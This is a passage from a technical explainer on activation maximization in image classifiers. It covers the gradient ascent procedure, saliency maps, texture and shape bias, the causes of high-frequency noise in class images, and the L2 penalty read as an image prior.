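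The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise describes the results as heavily dependent on the initial image. Nguyen and colleagues, however, observed that different starting images often lead to similar results. This seeming conflict may be partly about what counts as similar, since two images can differ in almost every pixel and still show the same kind of object part in different places. One image per class is too few to tell how varied the optima are. Yosinski and colleagues published nine images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and suggested that the variation among them helps show which changes a unit tolerates.

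The penalty's strength, λ, also matters more than in the linear case. If the score grew exactly in proportion to the image, λ would still affect only the contrast. But networks add constants at every layer, so a faint image and a strong one can activate different units. Changing λ can then change the pattern too, much as the choice of norm did for Berkes and Wiskott's functions.

### The procedure as a program

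The whole method takes only a few lines in any software that can compute gradients:

1. Load the trained classifier, freeze its weights and switch off any randomness that was only for training. Choose a class c, a penalty λ, a step size η and a maximum number of steps.
2. Create an image I of the size that the network accepts, with every value set to 0.
3. Run I through the network and read off S_c(I), before the softmax.
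4. Backpropagate from S_c(I) to the pixels to get the input gradient g.
5. Replace I with (1 − 2ηλ) × I + η × g.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until S_c(I) − λ||I||² has nearly stopped rising or the maximum number of steps is reached.
7. Add the mean training image, cut off any values below 0 or above 255, and display the result.

The last step needs the cutoff because the penalty discourages extreme pixel values but doesn't rule them out. The displayed picture can therefore differ slightly from the input that the network scored. Running the displayed picture through the classifier again is a useful check on whether it still gets a high score.

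The 2013 paper gives no settings, so a programmer has to find them in later work or by experiment. The 2014 replication used a decay rate of 0.01 for the images it made with only an L2 penalty. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of four kinds of regularization and kept the four combinations that complemented each other best. Their decay rates were 0, 0.3, 0.0001 and 0, so the best value depends heavily on the other regularization used. They also found that too much decay makes the optimization fail. This may be because, as the formula for the linear case shows, the image shrinks in proportion to 1/λ, and with a large enough λ it never gets far from the average photograph.

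The result is less sensitive to the number of steps. Nguyen and colleagues suggest stopping after a set number or once the activation reaches a chosen threshold. Mahendran and Vedaldi used 300 steps and considered this conservative. For the deepest layers, the process took a few minutes on a CPU, nearly all of it spent computing the network's gradient. A GPU was at least ten times faster.

The basic rule has changed little since. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) still add a multiple of the gradient of a class score at each of 1,000 steps. They apply it to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a set of patches. Their program adjusts the strengths of the wave patterns that make up the image instead of its pixels, so the ascent follows a different path under the same rule.

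### Saliency maps

The same 2013 paper introduced a second use of the input gradient, the saliency map, which involves no ascent. Simonyan and colleagues took a real photograph, computed the gradient of a class score once, and kept the largest absolute value among the three colors at each pixel. The map is bright where a small change to the photograph would affect the score most, which they expected to be where the object is. Unlike a class image, a saliency map is specific to one photograph. They also showed that the gradient is nearly the same as the reconstruction that Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolutional network produces when it projects an activation back to the pixels. The two methods differ only where the classifier replaces negative values with zero. At those units, backpropagation blocks the returning signal if the unit's original input was negative, while the deconvolutional network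 blocks it if the signal itself is negative. If a unit's input was −2 and the returning signal is 5, backpropagation passes on 0 and the deconvolutional network passes on 5. One advantage of the gradient is that it can be computed for any unit, including the class scores in the final layer, whereas the deconvolutional method was designed for convolutional layers.

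## What did the images show about how a network represents a class?

The class images of 2013 contain recognizable pieces of objects but no single coherent object. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* lists dog faces, fox ears and cup handles among these pieces. The same piece tends to appear at several places in one image. Simonyan and colleagues commented on this only once, writing in a caption that "different aspects of class appearance are captured in a single image". In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) described the result as a composite of object parts in different styles all over the image.

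The overall colors of a class image are less informative about the class than the parts are. Wei and colleagues found the colors unnatural and traced this to the network's weak response to broad areas of color. In a related experiment, they tried to reconstruct a photograph from its activations in the last convolutional layer, starting from copies with the red, green and blue values swapped. The six resulting images had garish, clearly different colors, but their activations all differed from the original's by less than 1%.

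### Why parts repeat

A toy example, much simpler than any real classifier, shows why repetition pays. Let the template u be a fox ear on the left of the image and v the same ear on the right. The two ears share no pixels, so u and v are orthogonal (u · v = 0), and each has norm 1. The score adds up the two matches and ignores negative ones:

S(x) = max(0, u · x) + max(0, v · x)

Now write the image as x = a u + b v, where a and b are the strengths of the two ears and neither is negative. The score is a + b and the L2 penalty is λ(a² + b²). The best strength for each ear is 1/(2λ), whatever the other is doing, so the best image is

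x* = (u + v) / (2λ)

Its score minus penalty is 1/(2λ). The best image with only one ear reaches 1/(4λ), half as much.

With λ = 0.5, a single ear of strength 1 has a score of 1 and a penalty of 0.5, so its net score (score minus penalty) is 0.5. Doubling its strength would raise both the score and the penalty to 2, for a net score of 0. Adding a second ear of strength 1 instead would raise the score to 2 but the penalty only to 1, for a net score of 1. With room for n separate ears, the highest possible net score is n/(4λ), so the ascent keeps adding ears until the image is full. The fixed norm used in 2009 has a similar effect, since splitting a norm of ρ equally between two ears gives a score of √2 × ρ, compared with ρ for one ear.

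In the earlier example with two templates, the score was the larger of the two matches, not their sum, so the ascent settled on one template. In real networks, pooling takes the larger match, but later layers add up evidence from the whole image.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet, a classifier that computes the evidence for each class separately in every small patch of a photograph and combines this evidence only by averaging it over all patches. They point out that an image of five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, BagNet had the correct class among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 82.3% for the network used to make the 2013 class images. Good accuracy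 on ImageNet is therefore not evidence that a network has learned how the parts of an object fit together.

### Removing the extra copies

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports a direct test of whether repetition raises a network's confidence. Besides some gradient ascent runs, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps those that the classifier gives a higher probability. A small auxiliary network computed each pixel's color from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns. Many of the images contained features of their class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" and a grid of buttons for "remote control".

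The auxiliary network favors repetition anyway, so the repeated elements might have had no effect on the classifier. To test this, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune removed some of the copies by hand. This slightly lowered the probability of the class in many images, so the extra copies had been raising it. They concluded that networks tend to learn low-level and middle-level features rather than the global structure of objects. They argued that a network that had properly learned global structure should give a lower probability to an image with many pairs of fox ears, because real photographs almost never contain them.

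The size of the drop is hard to interpret because, when a probability is close to 1, large changes in the scores barely change it. If the other scores stay the same, the class score has to drop by about 2.3 for the probability to fall from 99.99% to 99.9%.

The conclusion also goes further than the test. Suppose the toy network is somewhat sensitive to layout and discounts the weaker ear by a fraction k whenever both are present:

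S = a + b − k × min(a, b)

The best image then has one ear of strength 1/(2λ) and another of strength (1 − k)/(2λ). If k is 0.6, the network discards most of the evidence from the extra ear, but the ear still appears in the class image at 40% of the first ear's strength, and removing it lowers the score. The extra ear disappears only when k reaches 1. Repeated parts therefore show only that a network doesn't fully discount extra copies, and it may still have learned something about layout.

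### Beetles, terriers and monasteries

Yosinski and Clune were also among the researchers who soon questioned the pessimistic reading. On that reading, as Yosinski and colleagues described it, a network trained only to tell classes apart can recognize a jaguar by its spots and ignore its four legs. They suggested that earlier class images had lacked structure because the regularizers were too weak. With stronger ones, they obtained beetles whose structure spanned more than 100 pixels, in images 227 pixels wide. They concluded that the network's weights encode the jaguar's spots and, to some extent, its four legs too.

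Yosinski and colleagues used simple regularizers, such as blurring the image and setting unimportant pixels to zero. These contain no information about beetles, so the long-range structure must have come from the classifier, which is good evidence that the weights hold some information about layout. But they selected four interpretable images for most of the classes they printed, so the beetles may be better than average. A span of 100 pixels is also not large for a network like AlexNet. According to Wei and colleagues, each position in the output of its last convolutional layer depends on a region 195 pixels across. A single unit in that layer could respond to a whole beetle as one large pattern, without any later layer combining legs, head and shell.

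Wei and colleagues looked for layout more directly. The last convolutional layer of their network passes on a 6 by 6 grid of positions. They ran the ascent with only some of these positions switched on to see which features raise the class score in each part of the image. For "terrier", they got similar dog heads everywhere. For "monastery", they got domes at the top, windows in the middle and doors at the bottom. So the network had learned a rough vertical order for monasteries but almost none for terriers, which makes sense because a terrier's head can be anywhere in a photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded from their own visualizations that the fully connected layers tolerate large changes in an object's layout.

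The two sides are partly answering different questions. The beetles and monasteries show that layout can raise a class score. The inference from the fox ears is about how much a network needs layout to recognize something, and class images are poorly suited to settling that question. Answering it requires tests on images in which the parts are intact but in the wrong places, or in which an object has the shape of one class and the surface of another.

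### Texture and shape in later classifiers

The best-known test of the second type uses images that combine the shape of one class with the texture, or surface pattern, of another. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and colleagues (2018) combined the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and no cat was among its top three answers. People mostly classified such images by shape. This seemed to confirm that networks recognize surfaces and small parts rather than whole objects. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that the bias depends on the training images, since the same architecture learned to rely on shape when trained on photographs repainted in random styles.

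Later work found problems with the test. In the mixed images, the texture covers the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that when the background was masked in white and then gradually restored, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion to the amount restored. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues found that many of the images are hard to recognize. When they allowed all 1,000 classes as answers, convolutional networks gave the shape's class for 4% of the images and the texture's class for 21%. With cleaner images and a score based on how highly the network ranks each correct class, ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference.

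Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, damaged one kind of information at a time, instead of putting different kinds in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, each about 75 pixels wide, to disrupt the overall arrangement. A 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also broke up individual parts. To disrupt texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

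| | 9 shuffled pieces | 36 shuffled pieces | Smoothed texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP vision transformer, trained with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the form of parts, rather than on texture. The first two columns are also relevant to the 2013 images. Moving large pieces around lowers the basic ResNet-50's accuracy only a little, but cutting up the parts lowers it severely. Such a network would probably produce class images full of well-formed ears and faces in no particular arrangement. However, people also did well with the nine shuffled pieces, so high accuracy on this test doesn't mean that a viewer ignores arrangement. One large piece may be enough to identify the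 object.

Researchers still dispute how much networks rely on texture. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) object that shuffling may destroy more useful information than smoothing does. They measured damage by how much less well a fixed set of hand-designed image features separated the categories, and compared blurring with bending the image at equal levels of damage. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape. But damage to hand-designed features may not match damage to the features a network has learned. Bending also keeps neighboring parts next to each other, so this test is less relevant to arrangement than the shuffling test is.

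Visual anagrams make arrangement easier to isolate. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it recognizes both images. Since the patches are identical, it can't succeed by adding up evidence from separate patches. Chance is about 1.2%, and BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, well above chance but far below the best of the 86 networks tested.

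Vision transformers trained without labels or on images with captions scored highest. One trained with captions scored 77.8%, while one trained on class labels scored 23.6%, although their accuracy on ImageNet was nearly the same. Training on repainted photographs made networks prefer shape over texture but had little or no effect on their anagram scores, so preferring shape is evidently different from using the arrangement of parts.

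For standard convolutional classifiers, the 2014 inference about global structure has held up fairly well, though these networks are somewhat sensitive to layout. The claim that they respond mainly to texture is much less certain. None of these tests included the 2013 network, but it was probably at least as biased toward texture as ResNet-50, since *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that architectures with higher ImageNet accuracy generally have less texture bias.

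### Dumbbells with arms

Class images can also contain things that aren't part of the object. In June 2015, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published images that one of their networks produced for "dumbbell" in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog. They started from random noise and required neighboring pixels to be correlated, as in natural images. The results included dumbbells, but always with a muscular arm attached. They guessed that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and suggested that visualization could help correct such training mishaps.

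They didn't report checking the training photographs, but Brendel and Bethge later explained a similar case. Their BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people who catch a tench tend to hold it up in photographs. Brendel and Bethge knew exactly how much evidence each patch contributed, so there is little doubt that the fingers raised the class score.

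The arm in the dumbbell image suggests that arms raise the "dumbbell" score, but not that they are necessary for a high score. Let u now stand for a dumbbell and v for an arm, with strengths a and b as before. One toy network responds to either, with the score a + b. Another responds only when both are present, with the score 2 × min(a, b). Both have the same class image, (u + v)/(2λ), with the same score. But for a photograph of a dumbbell on a rack, with a = 1 and b = 0, the first network gives a score of 1 and the second gives 0. Finding out whether arms are necessary therefore requires a test on photographs without them.

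### Several styles of one class

A class usually covers objects that look quite different. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of dogs, which a classifier should recognize both from a close-up of the face and from a wider view in profile. An image made by gradient ascent can mix such views, as in the 2013 composites, or show only one of them.

Wei and colleagues separated the styles. They grouped the photographs of a class by their activations in the layer just below the class scores. For each group, they ran the ascent using only the units in that layer that were active for the group. The resulting images differed in scale, viewing angle, color and content. "Orange" and "pool table", for example, each produced two clearly different styles. In their account, the 2013 images are composites because the ascent uses all of the layer's units at once.

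The pictures look more natural than the 2013 images, partly because Wei and colleagues pulled each patch toward similar patches from real photographs, which for class images came from the same class. The realistic colors and surfaces therefore come partly from those photographs. The grouping is also based on photographs, so it can show only styles that occur in the dataset.

In another experiment, without using the groups, Wei and colleagues switched off a random half of the units in the two fully connected layers below the class scores, as the training technique dropout does, and ran the ascent on the remaining network. Switching off different halves produced images with different poses, species, layouts and scales. Changing the random starting image affected the style less. This may be why different starts often give similar images, and it means that a set of images made from different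 starts can miss whole styles.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, a single run of an evolutionary algorithm tended to produce similar images for related classes, such as three kinds of lizard or three kinds of small, fluffy dog. A separate run produced a different type of image for the same classes, and the network again gave them high probabilities. The network therefore had several sets of features that could each identify the same class, and any one image showed only some of them.

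A viewer can't tell from one image per class how many such sets there are, or how often each one determines the network's answer on real photographs. The parts of a composite also may not belong together. For example, a large dog's face next to a small one could mean that the network represents close-ups and distant views as separate styles, or that it detects a single face pattern at any size.

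## Why does the method produce noise when nothing restrains it?

Without a regularizer, gradient ascent on a classifier's output mostly produces noise, even when the classifier gives the class a probability close to 1. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* showed this in 2014 by replicating Simonyan and colleagues' procedure on a publicly available copy of AlexNet. When Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used no penalty, they stopped each ascent once the probability P_c reached 99.99%, and the images were mostly unrecognizable. With the L2 penalty, the images were clearer but the average probability was slightly lower, because the ascent was also minimizing the penalty.

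Real photographs rarely get such high values. The same network's median confidence was 60.3% across the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and 86.7% across those it classified correctly.

*Feature Visualization* reports that neither longer runs nor careful tuning of the step size removes the noise, though stopping the ascent at 99.99% may contribute to it by ending the run before anything recognizable forms. In longer runs, some of what a unit genuinely detects does tend to appear eventually, but high-frequency patterns still dominate the image. These patterns change sharply from one pixel to the next, like grain or a fine checkerboard.

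Researchers have offered four main explanations, two for why meaningless patterns can raise a score so much and two for why the patterns are so fine-grained.

### Many small changes add up

A related failure is the adversarial example, an image that differs only slightly from a correctly classified one but that the classifier gets wrong, often with high confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks make these errors because they are too linear. Some researchers had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

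If a class score is linear in n pixel values, with weights of average size m, then raising every pixel that has a positive weight by a small amount ε and lowering every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount increases the score by ε × m × n. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the total effect grows with the number of pixels.

The copy of AlexNet in the 2014 experiment takes images of 227 by 227 pixels in three colors, or 154,587 numbers. Suppose that a linear classifier of the same size has weights of 0.01 and −0.01, and that pixel values run from 0 to 1, so that one brightness level is 1/255. Changing every pixel by one level in the favorable direction raises the score by

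154,587 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 6.06

If the direction of each change is random instead, most of the effects cancel out. The score typically moves by only

√154,587 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

The coordinated change is therefore about 393 times as effective as random noise of the same strength, although a person could hardly see either.

A gain of 6.06 in the class score greatly increases the softmax probability. If the class starts with a probability of 0.1% and the other scores stay the same, one brightness level raises the probability to about 30%, two levels to 99.5%, and three to above 99.99%.

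Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed that this kind of change works on real classifiers. They changed how GoogLeNet, a deep convolutional network, classified a photograph by moving each pixel about one brightness level up or down, according to the sign of the gradient. They also trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by a quarter of its range raised this classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The most damaging change is the pattern of the weights' signs, which they noted a person would not readily connect with 3s or 7s.

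Unrestrained gradient ascent on a class score exploits the same sensitivity, but starts from a blank image instead of a photograph. *Feature Visualization* therefore describes the resulting images as adversarial examples.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear explanation. A network that is linear in pieces has a separate linear formula for each region of images, and the study counted how many regions a straight line crosses between an ordinary image and an adversarial one. The two images lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed more boundaries than lines in random directions did. This rules out the strictest version of the explanation, in which one linear formula covers both images. But a score can bend slightly at many boundaries and still rise fairly steadily, and the count doesn't measure how sharp the bends are. The linear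 calculation still seems useful as an approximation, since a single step along the gradient's signs often produces an adversarial image.

The argument has a bigger gap when applied to class images. It explains how a faint, unnatural pattern can have a large effect, but not why the pattern should look like grain. Small changes add up whether the weights form a fine pattern or a smooth one. If a linear classifier's template for "horse" is a broad brown shape, the ascent will draw a broad brown shape.

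### Scores far from the training photographs

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's leading hypothesis was that training a classifier to tell classes apart divides the whole space of possible images into regions, one for each class, and that a region can be far larger than the part of it that contains training photographs. Gradient ascent can therefore move deep into a region, where the classifier is very confident, without coming near anything that looks like the class. They wrote that a generative model, by contrast, would also estimate how likely an image is, so it could discount a confident answer for an improbable image. Erhan and colleagues had already pointed to the same weakness in 2009, using Bayes' rule.

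Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed mathematically, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, that classifiers built with ReLU, which replaces negative responses with zero, almost always give high-confidence answers far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) sets out the underlying step. An image multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually stays within a single linear region, where every score changes at a constant rate.

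For example, suppose a classifier has two classes whose scores at high contrast are 0.5t and 0.3t, where t is the factor by which the image has been multiplied. The scores differ by 0.2t. The leading class therefore has a probability of 88% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 50, even though the pattern in the image is the same in both cases.

Hein and colleagues also found a training method that lowers a classifier's confidence far from the data while keeping it high on ordinary images, with much the same test error. A classifier's accuracy on photographs therefore doesn't determine how confident it is on other images. Finding images that the classifier labels with high confidence doesn't require gradients either. The 2014 experiments used an evolutionary algorithm that kept random changes when they raised the network's confidence. It produced images resembling television static that the network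 assigned to 45 of the classes with at least 99% confidence.

Yosinski and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem when they connected a network to a webcam. When the scene contained nothing from the 1,000 classes, the probabilities varied considerably in response to tiny changes in the input, often the camera's own noise, although the researchers had expected them to stay low and steady. The last three layers showed this sensitivity, while much of the computation in the lower layers was more stable.

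The result about extreme contrast applies only loosely to class images. Real pixel values can't go below 0 or above 255, and the calculation with 154,587 pixels suggests that an ascent doesn't need to go that far. Lack of constraint doesn't explain the grain either. Almost all possible images look like static, so an image drawn at random would be noisy, but an ascent starts near a smooth average photograph and follows the gradient. Explaining the grain therefore requires explaining why the gradient contains so much fine detail.

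### Weak signals with large weights

Yosinski and colleagues suggested that the statistics of photographs cause the noise. Natural images contain much more energy at low frequencies, in broad areas and gradual changes, than at high frequencies. Yosinski and colleagues compared the edge filters in the first layer of four separately trained networks, averaging their responses over the ImageNet validation set. The average activation was 90 for the five filters that detect the coarsest patterns and 5.4 for the five that detect the finest.

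A unit in the second layer may need information from both coarse and fine filters. The fine filters need larger connection weights to have a comparable influence. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same weights on its way down to the pixels, so it amplifies the fine patterns too.

The effect on a class image could be large. Let u be a coarse pattern and v a fine one, each with norm 1 and with no overlap between them (u · v = 0). Suppose that a typical photograph contains 90 units of u and 5.4 units of v, and that the network weights them so that they contribute equally:

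S(x) = u · x + 16.7 × (v · x)

Each pattern then adds about 90 to the score of the photograph. Under an L2 penalty, the best image is

x* = (u + 16.7v) / (2λ)

The coarse pattern is about 17 times as strong as the fine one in the photograph, and this ratio is reversed in the class image. Relative to the coarse pattern, the fine pattern is therefore nearly 280 times as strong in the class image as in the photograph. The L2 penalty doesn't correct this, because it penalizes a given amount of contrast equally at every frequency.

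Yosinski and colleagues called this explanation tentative. They reported the filters' activations, but not the weights that were supposed to compensate for them, and real networks may compensate only in part. They also assumed that a filter's average activation represents the whole distribution of its responses. This was usually true in the networks they had observed, but they wanted more study before drawing a firm conclusion.

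If the hypothesis is right, some of the apparent noise contains information about the class and may also help the classifier with real photographs. The network would be amplifying fine detail because that detail is useful but weak in photographs. Zhu and Cangelosi cite earlier evidence that networks can classify new images well using high-frequency features that people can't recognize.

### Checkerboards from strides and pooling

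The structure of convolutional networks is another source of fine patterns. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) is mainly about image-generating networks, whose output often has a faint checkerboard pattern. It traces the pattern to an operation that enlarges an image by having each point in the small image add to a square of pixels in the larger one. Where the squares overlap unevenly, some pixels receive more contributions than others. Backpropagation through a convolutional layer uses the same operation to carry the gradient down to the pixels.

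Filter positions overlap unevenly when the filter's width isn't a multiple of the stride, the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. For example, if a filter is three pixels wide with a stride of two, the pixels along a row alternate between lying under one filter position and two. If every weight is 1 and each position sends back a gradient of 1, the row's gradient is 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. In two dimensions, the row and column counts multiply, so some pixels get four times the gradient of others. AlexNet's first layer has filters 11 pixels wide and a stride of four, so some pixels lie under nine filter positions and others under only four.

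The gradient can vary sharply between neighboring pixels even when the filter covers every pixel equally often. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2 by 2 filter with a stride of two and weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. Each pixel lies under exactly one weight. The gradient of the sum of the layer's outputs is therefore 1 at three pixels in every 2 by 2 block and −1 at the fourth.

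Max pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small neighborhood, has a less regular effect. Only that response affects the output, so backpropagation sends the whole gradient to its position. If a gradient of 1 arrives at a neighborhood of four positions, one gets 1 and the others get 0. With average pooling, each would get 0.25. Since the location of the largest response depends on the image, the gradient becomes scattered and uneven. Odena and colleagues saw a less organized high-frequency pattern alongside the checkerboards and attributed it to max pooling.

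They also showed that these patterns end up in finished images. One test used DeepDream, a program that changes an image to strengthen whatever patterns a network detects in it. The artifacts were severe when the network stayed in one position relative to the image and weaker when the program moved it to a different position at each step, as you would expect if the grid depends on the position of the filters.

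Another test used image generators that learn from the gradients of a second network, the discriminator, which judges whether an image is real. When the discriminator's first layer had a stride of two, the generated images had a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels. With an ordinary convolution in that layer, the pattern was very mild.

A checkerboard in the gradient is accurate, because the classifier's score does depend more on some pixels than on their neighbors. But this unevenness comes from where the filters happen to fall, so it has nothing to do with what a bell pepper looks like.

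Classifiers don't seem to need the checkerboard noise in their gradients to be accurate. Herdt and colleagues replaced all but the first strided convolution in trained networks with smoother layers trained to give the same outputs. In a ResNet-50, this reduced the checkerboard noise in the gradients at the hidden layers and lowered accuracy on ImageNet only from 76.15% to 76.05%.

### Measuring the gradient

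In 2017, *Feature Visualization* described the patterns as not fully understood, though strides and pooling seemed to be an important part of the cause. Later researchers measured how much of the gradient lies at each frequency, mostly to improve saliency maps. Their results also apply to class images because, under the L2 penalty, a finished class image is a scaled copy of the class score's gradient at that image.

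In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues traced a ResNet-50's gradient from the class score back to the pixels, layer by layer. The share of high frequencies jumped at each max-pooling step and stayed roughly constant in between. Replacing max pooling with average pooling clearly reduced this share. In VGG16, another convolutional network, moving the pooling window one pixel at a time also reduced it, although increasing the stride from two to four made little further difference.

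An untrained ResNet-50 with random weights had nearly the same frequency profile as the trained one, so larger learned weights on fine filters can't be the main reason the trained network's gradient is rough. They may still add to the roughness or help determine which fine patterns the ascent strengthens for a particular class.

Besides pooling, the ReLU's sharp corner at zero also contributes to the noise. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) replaced this corner with a smooth curve and trained networks that differed only in the degree of smoothing. On four sets of images, with training repeated ten times for each, sharper corners led to more high-frequency content in the gradient on average.

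*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) attributes part of the noise to the act of taking a gradient. Consider the function

f(x) = sin(x) + 0.01 × sin(100x)

In the function sin(x) + 0.01 sin(100x), the second term is a ripple only 1% as high as the main wave, but in the slope, cos(x) + cos(100x), the ripple is as large as the wave. A network's score can therefore look smooth as the image changes while its gradient fluctuates strongly. The frequencies in this example describe how the score varies with pixel values, not how the picture varies across the image. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the two are linked in images because neighboring pixels tend to have similar values.

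Researchers disagree about whether to treat this fine detail as noise. Muzellec and colleagues removed most of the high frequencies from gradients and found that the filtered gradients predicted changes in the network's output almost as well as the originals. They concluded that the high frequencies carry little information. Mehrpanah and colleagues see the roughness as a sign that the network relies on fine detail, and they warn that smoothing a gradient amounts to explaining a different, smoother function.

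These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the linear example, random changes of one brightness level moved the score by about 0.015, while a coordinated change of the same size moved it by about 6. A component of the gradient can therefore have almost no effect on the score when an image changes in typical ways, but a large effect when an ascent follows it exactly. Filtering may be harmless for a saliency map of a photograph, but for a class image that depends on what the image is meant to show.

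If max pooling is a major cause of the noise, vision transformers, which don't use it, should have smoother gradients. Consistent with this, Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering helped vision transformers less than it helped convolutional networks. But transformer gradients still contain artifacts, and *DAVE* (2026), a method for explaining vision transformers' decisions, includes a step to suppress the high-frequency ones. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) treats pooling as the likely reason gradient-based explanations perform poorly on convolutional networks. In work on image generators, *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) calls drift toward high-frequency noise the central failure its regularizers must address.

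All four explanations can be true at once. Small changes add up over many pixels, and training on photographs does little to stop them from adding up to something unnatural, but neither fact makes one kind of pattern more likely than another. Strides tend to produce a regular, evenly spaced grid, while max pooling tends to produce irregular grain. If networks give larger weights to fine filters, the result should be grain and fine stripes that vary with the class. The measurements leave little doubt that strides, max pooling and sharp ReLU corners roughen the gradient. They don't show how much of the noise in a finished class image comes from each, because they were made mainly on photographs, and gradient ascent soon produces images unlike photographs.

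### Why the 2009 networks mostly escaped

Erhan and colleagues ran an ascent restrained only by a fixed norm and still got strokes, edges and corners, but their images were tiny. The digits had 784 pixel values and the natural patches had 144. With weights of equal size, a coordinated change is more effective than a random one by a factor of the square root of the number of pixel values. This factor is 28 for the digits and 12 for the patches, compared with 393 for AlexNet.

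The structure of the networks also helped, because their layers were densely connected, with no strides or pooling to leave a grid in the gradient, and used smooth sigmoids instead of ReLUs. The natural patches had been whitened, which evens out the energy at different frequencies. Fine patterns were therefore not especially weak in the training data, and training did not push the networks to give them extra weight. Rescaling each image to the average norm of the dataset also kept the ascent from reaching the extreme contrasts at which ReLU classifiers become overconfident.

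Small image size alone probably doesn't explain the 2009 results. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for 3s and 7s also worked on small images of digits, and its most damaging pattern still looked meaningless, although it took changes of about 64 brightness levels per pixel instead of one. That classifier had learned only to separate two labels, while the 2009 networks had learned to reconstruct or generate their training images, so their units had to capture how pixels depend on one another. Le and colleagues' network also learned without labels, and ascent on its face unit produced a recognizable face even though the network took in 120,000 numbers per image. But these networks differed from later classifiers in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training without labels.

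## What does the L2 penalty do, and why was more needed?

The L2 penalty keeps the pixel values of a class image from growing too large, but it does little to reduce the fine grain that dominates images made without restraints. Researchers therefore added other restraints, from blurring the image to producing it with a separate image generator. Every restraint rests on an assumption about which images are likely, and the one behind the L2 penalty explains why the grain remains.

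### The penalty as an image prior

The ascent maximizes S_c(I) − λ||I||². The exponential function rises with its argument, so the same image also maximizes

exp(S_c(I)) × exp(−λ||I||²)

The second factor is a product of terms exp(−λx²), one for each pixel value x. Apart from a constant, each term is a Gaussian bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/(2λ). The penalty is therefore an image prior in which every pixel value varies independently around the average photograph. If λ is 0.005, for example, the variance is 100 and the standard deviation is 10 brightness levels. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a penalty λR(I) corresponds to a prior proportional to exp(−λR(I)).

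An image drawn at random from the L2 prior would look like static added to the average photograph, because the prior treats each pixel as independent of the others. Real photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, and the sum of its squared pixel values equals, up to a constant factor, the sum of the squared strengths of those waves. The L2 penalty therefore penalizes a broad, gradual wave as much as a fine ripple of equal strength.

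Suppose that a linear score depends on a coarse wave of strength a, with one cycle across the image, and a fine wave of strength b, with ten cycles:

S = a + 3b

Under the penalty λ(a² + b²), the best image has a = 1/(2λ) and b = 3/(2λ). The fine wave is three times as strong as the coarse one whatever λ is, and a larger λ only makes both fainter. Now weight each squared strength by the square of the wave's frequency, which is 1 for the coarse wave and 100 for the fine one. The penalty becomes λ(a² + 100b²), and the best b falls to 3/(200λ). With λ = 0.5, the results are:

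| Penalty | Coarse wave a | Fine wave b | Ratio b/a | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
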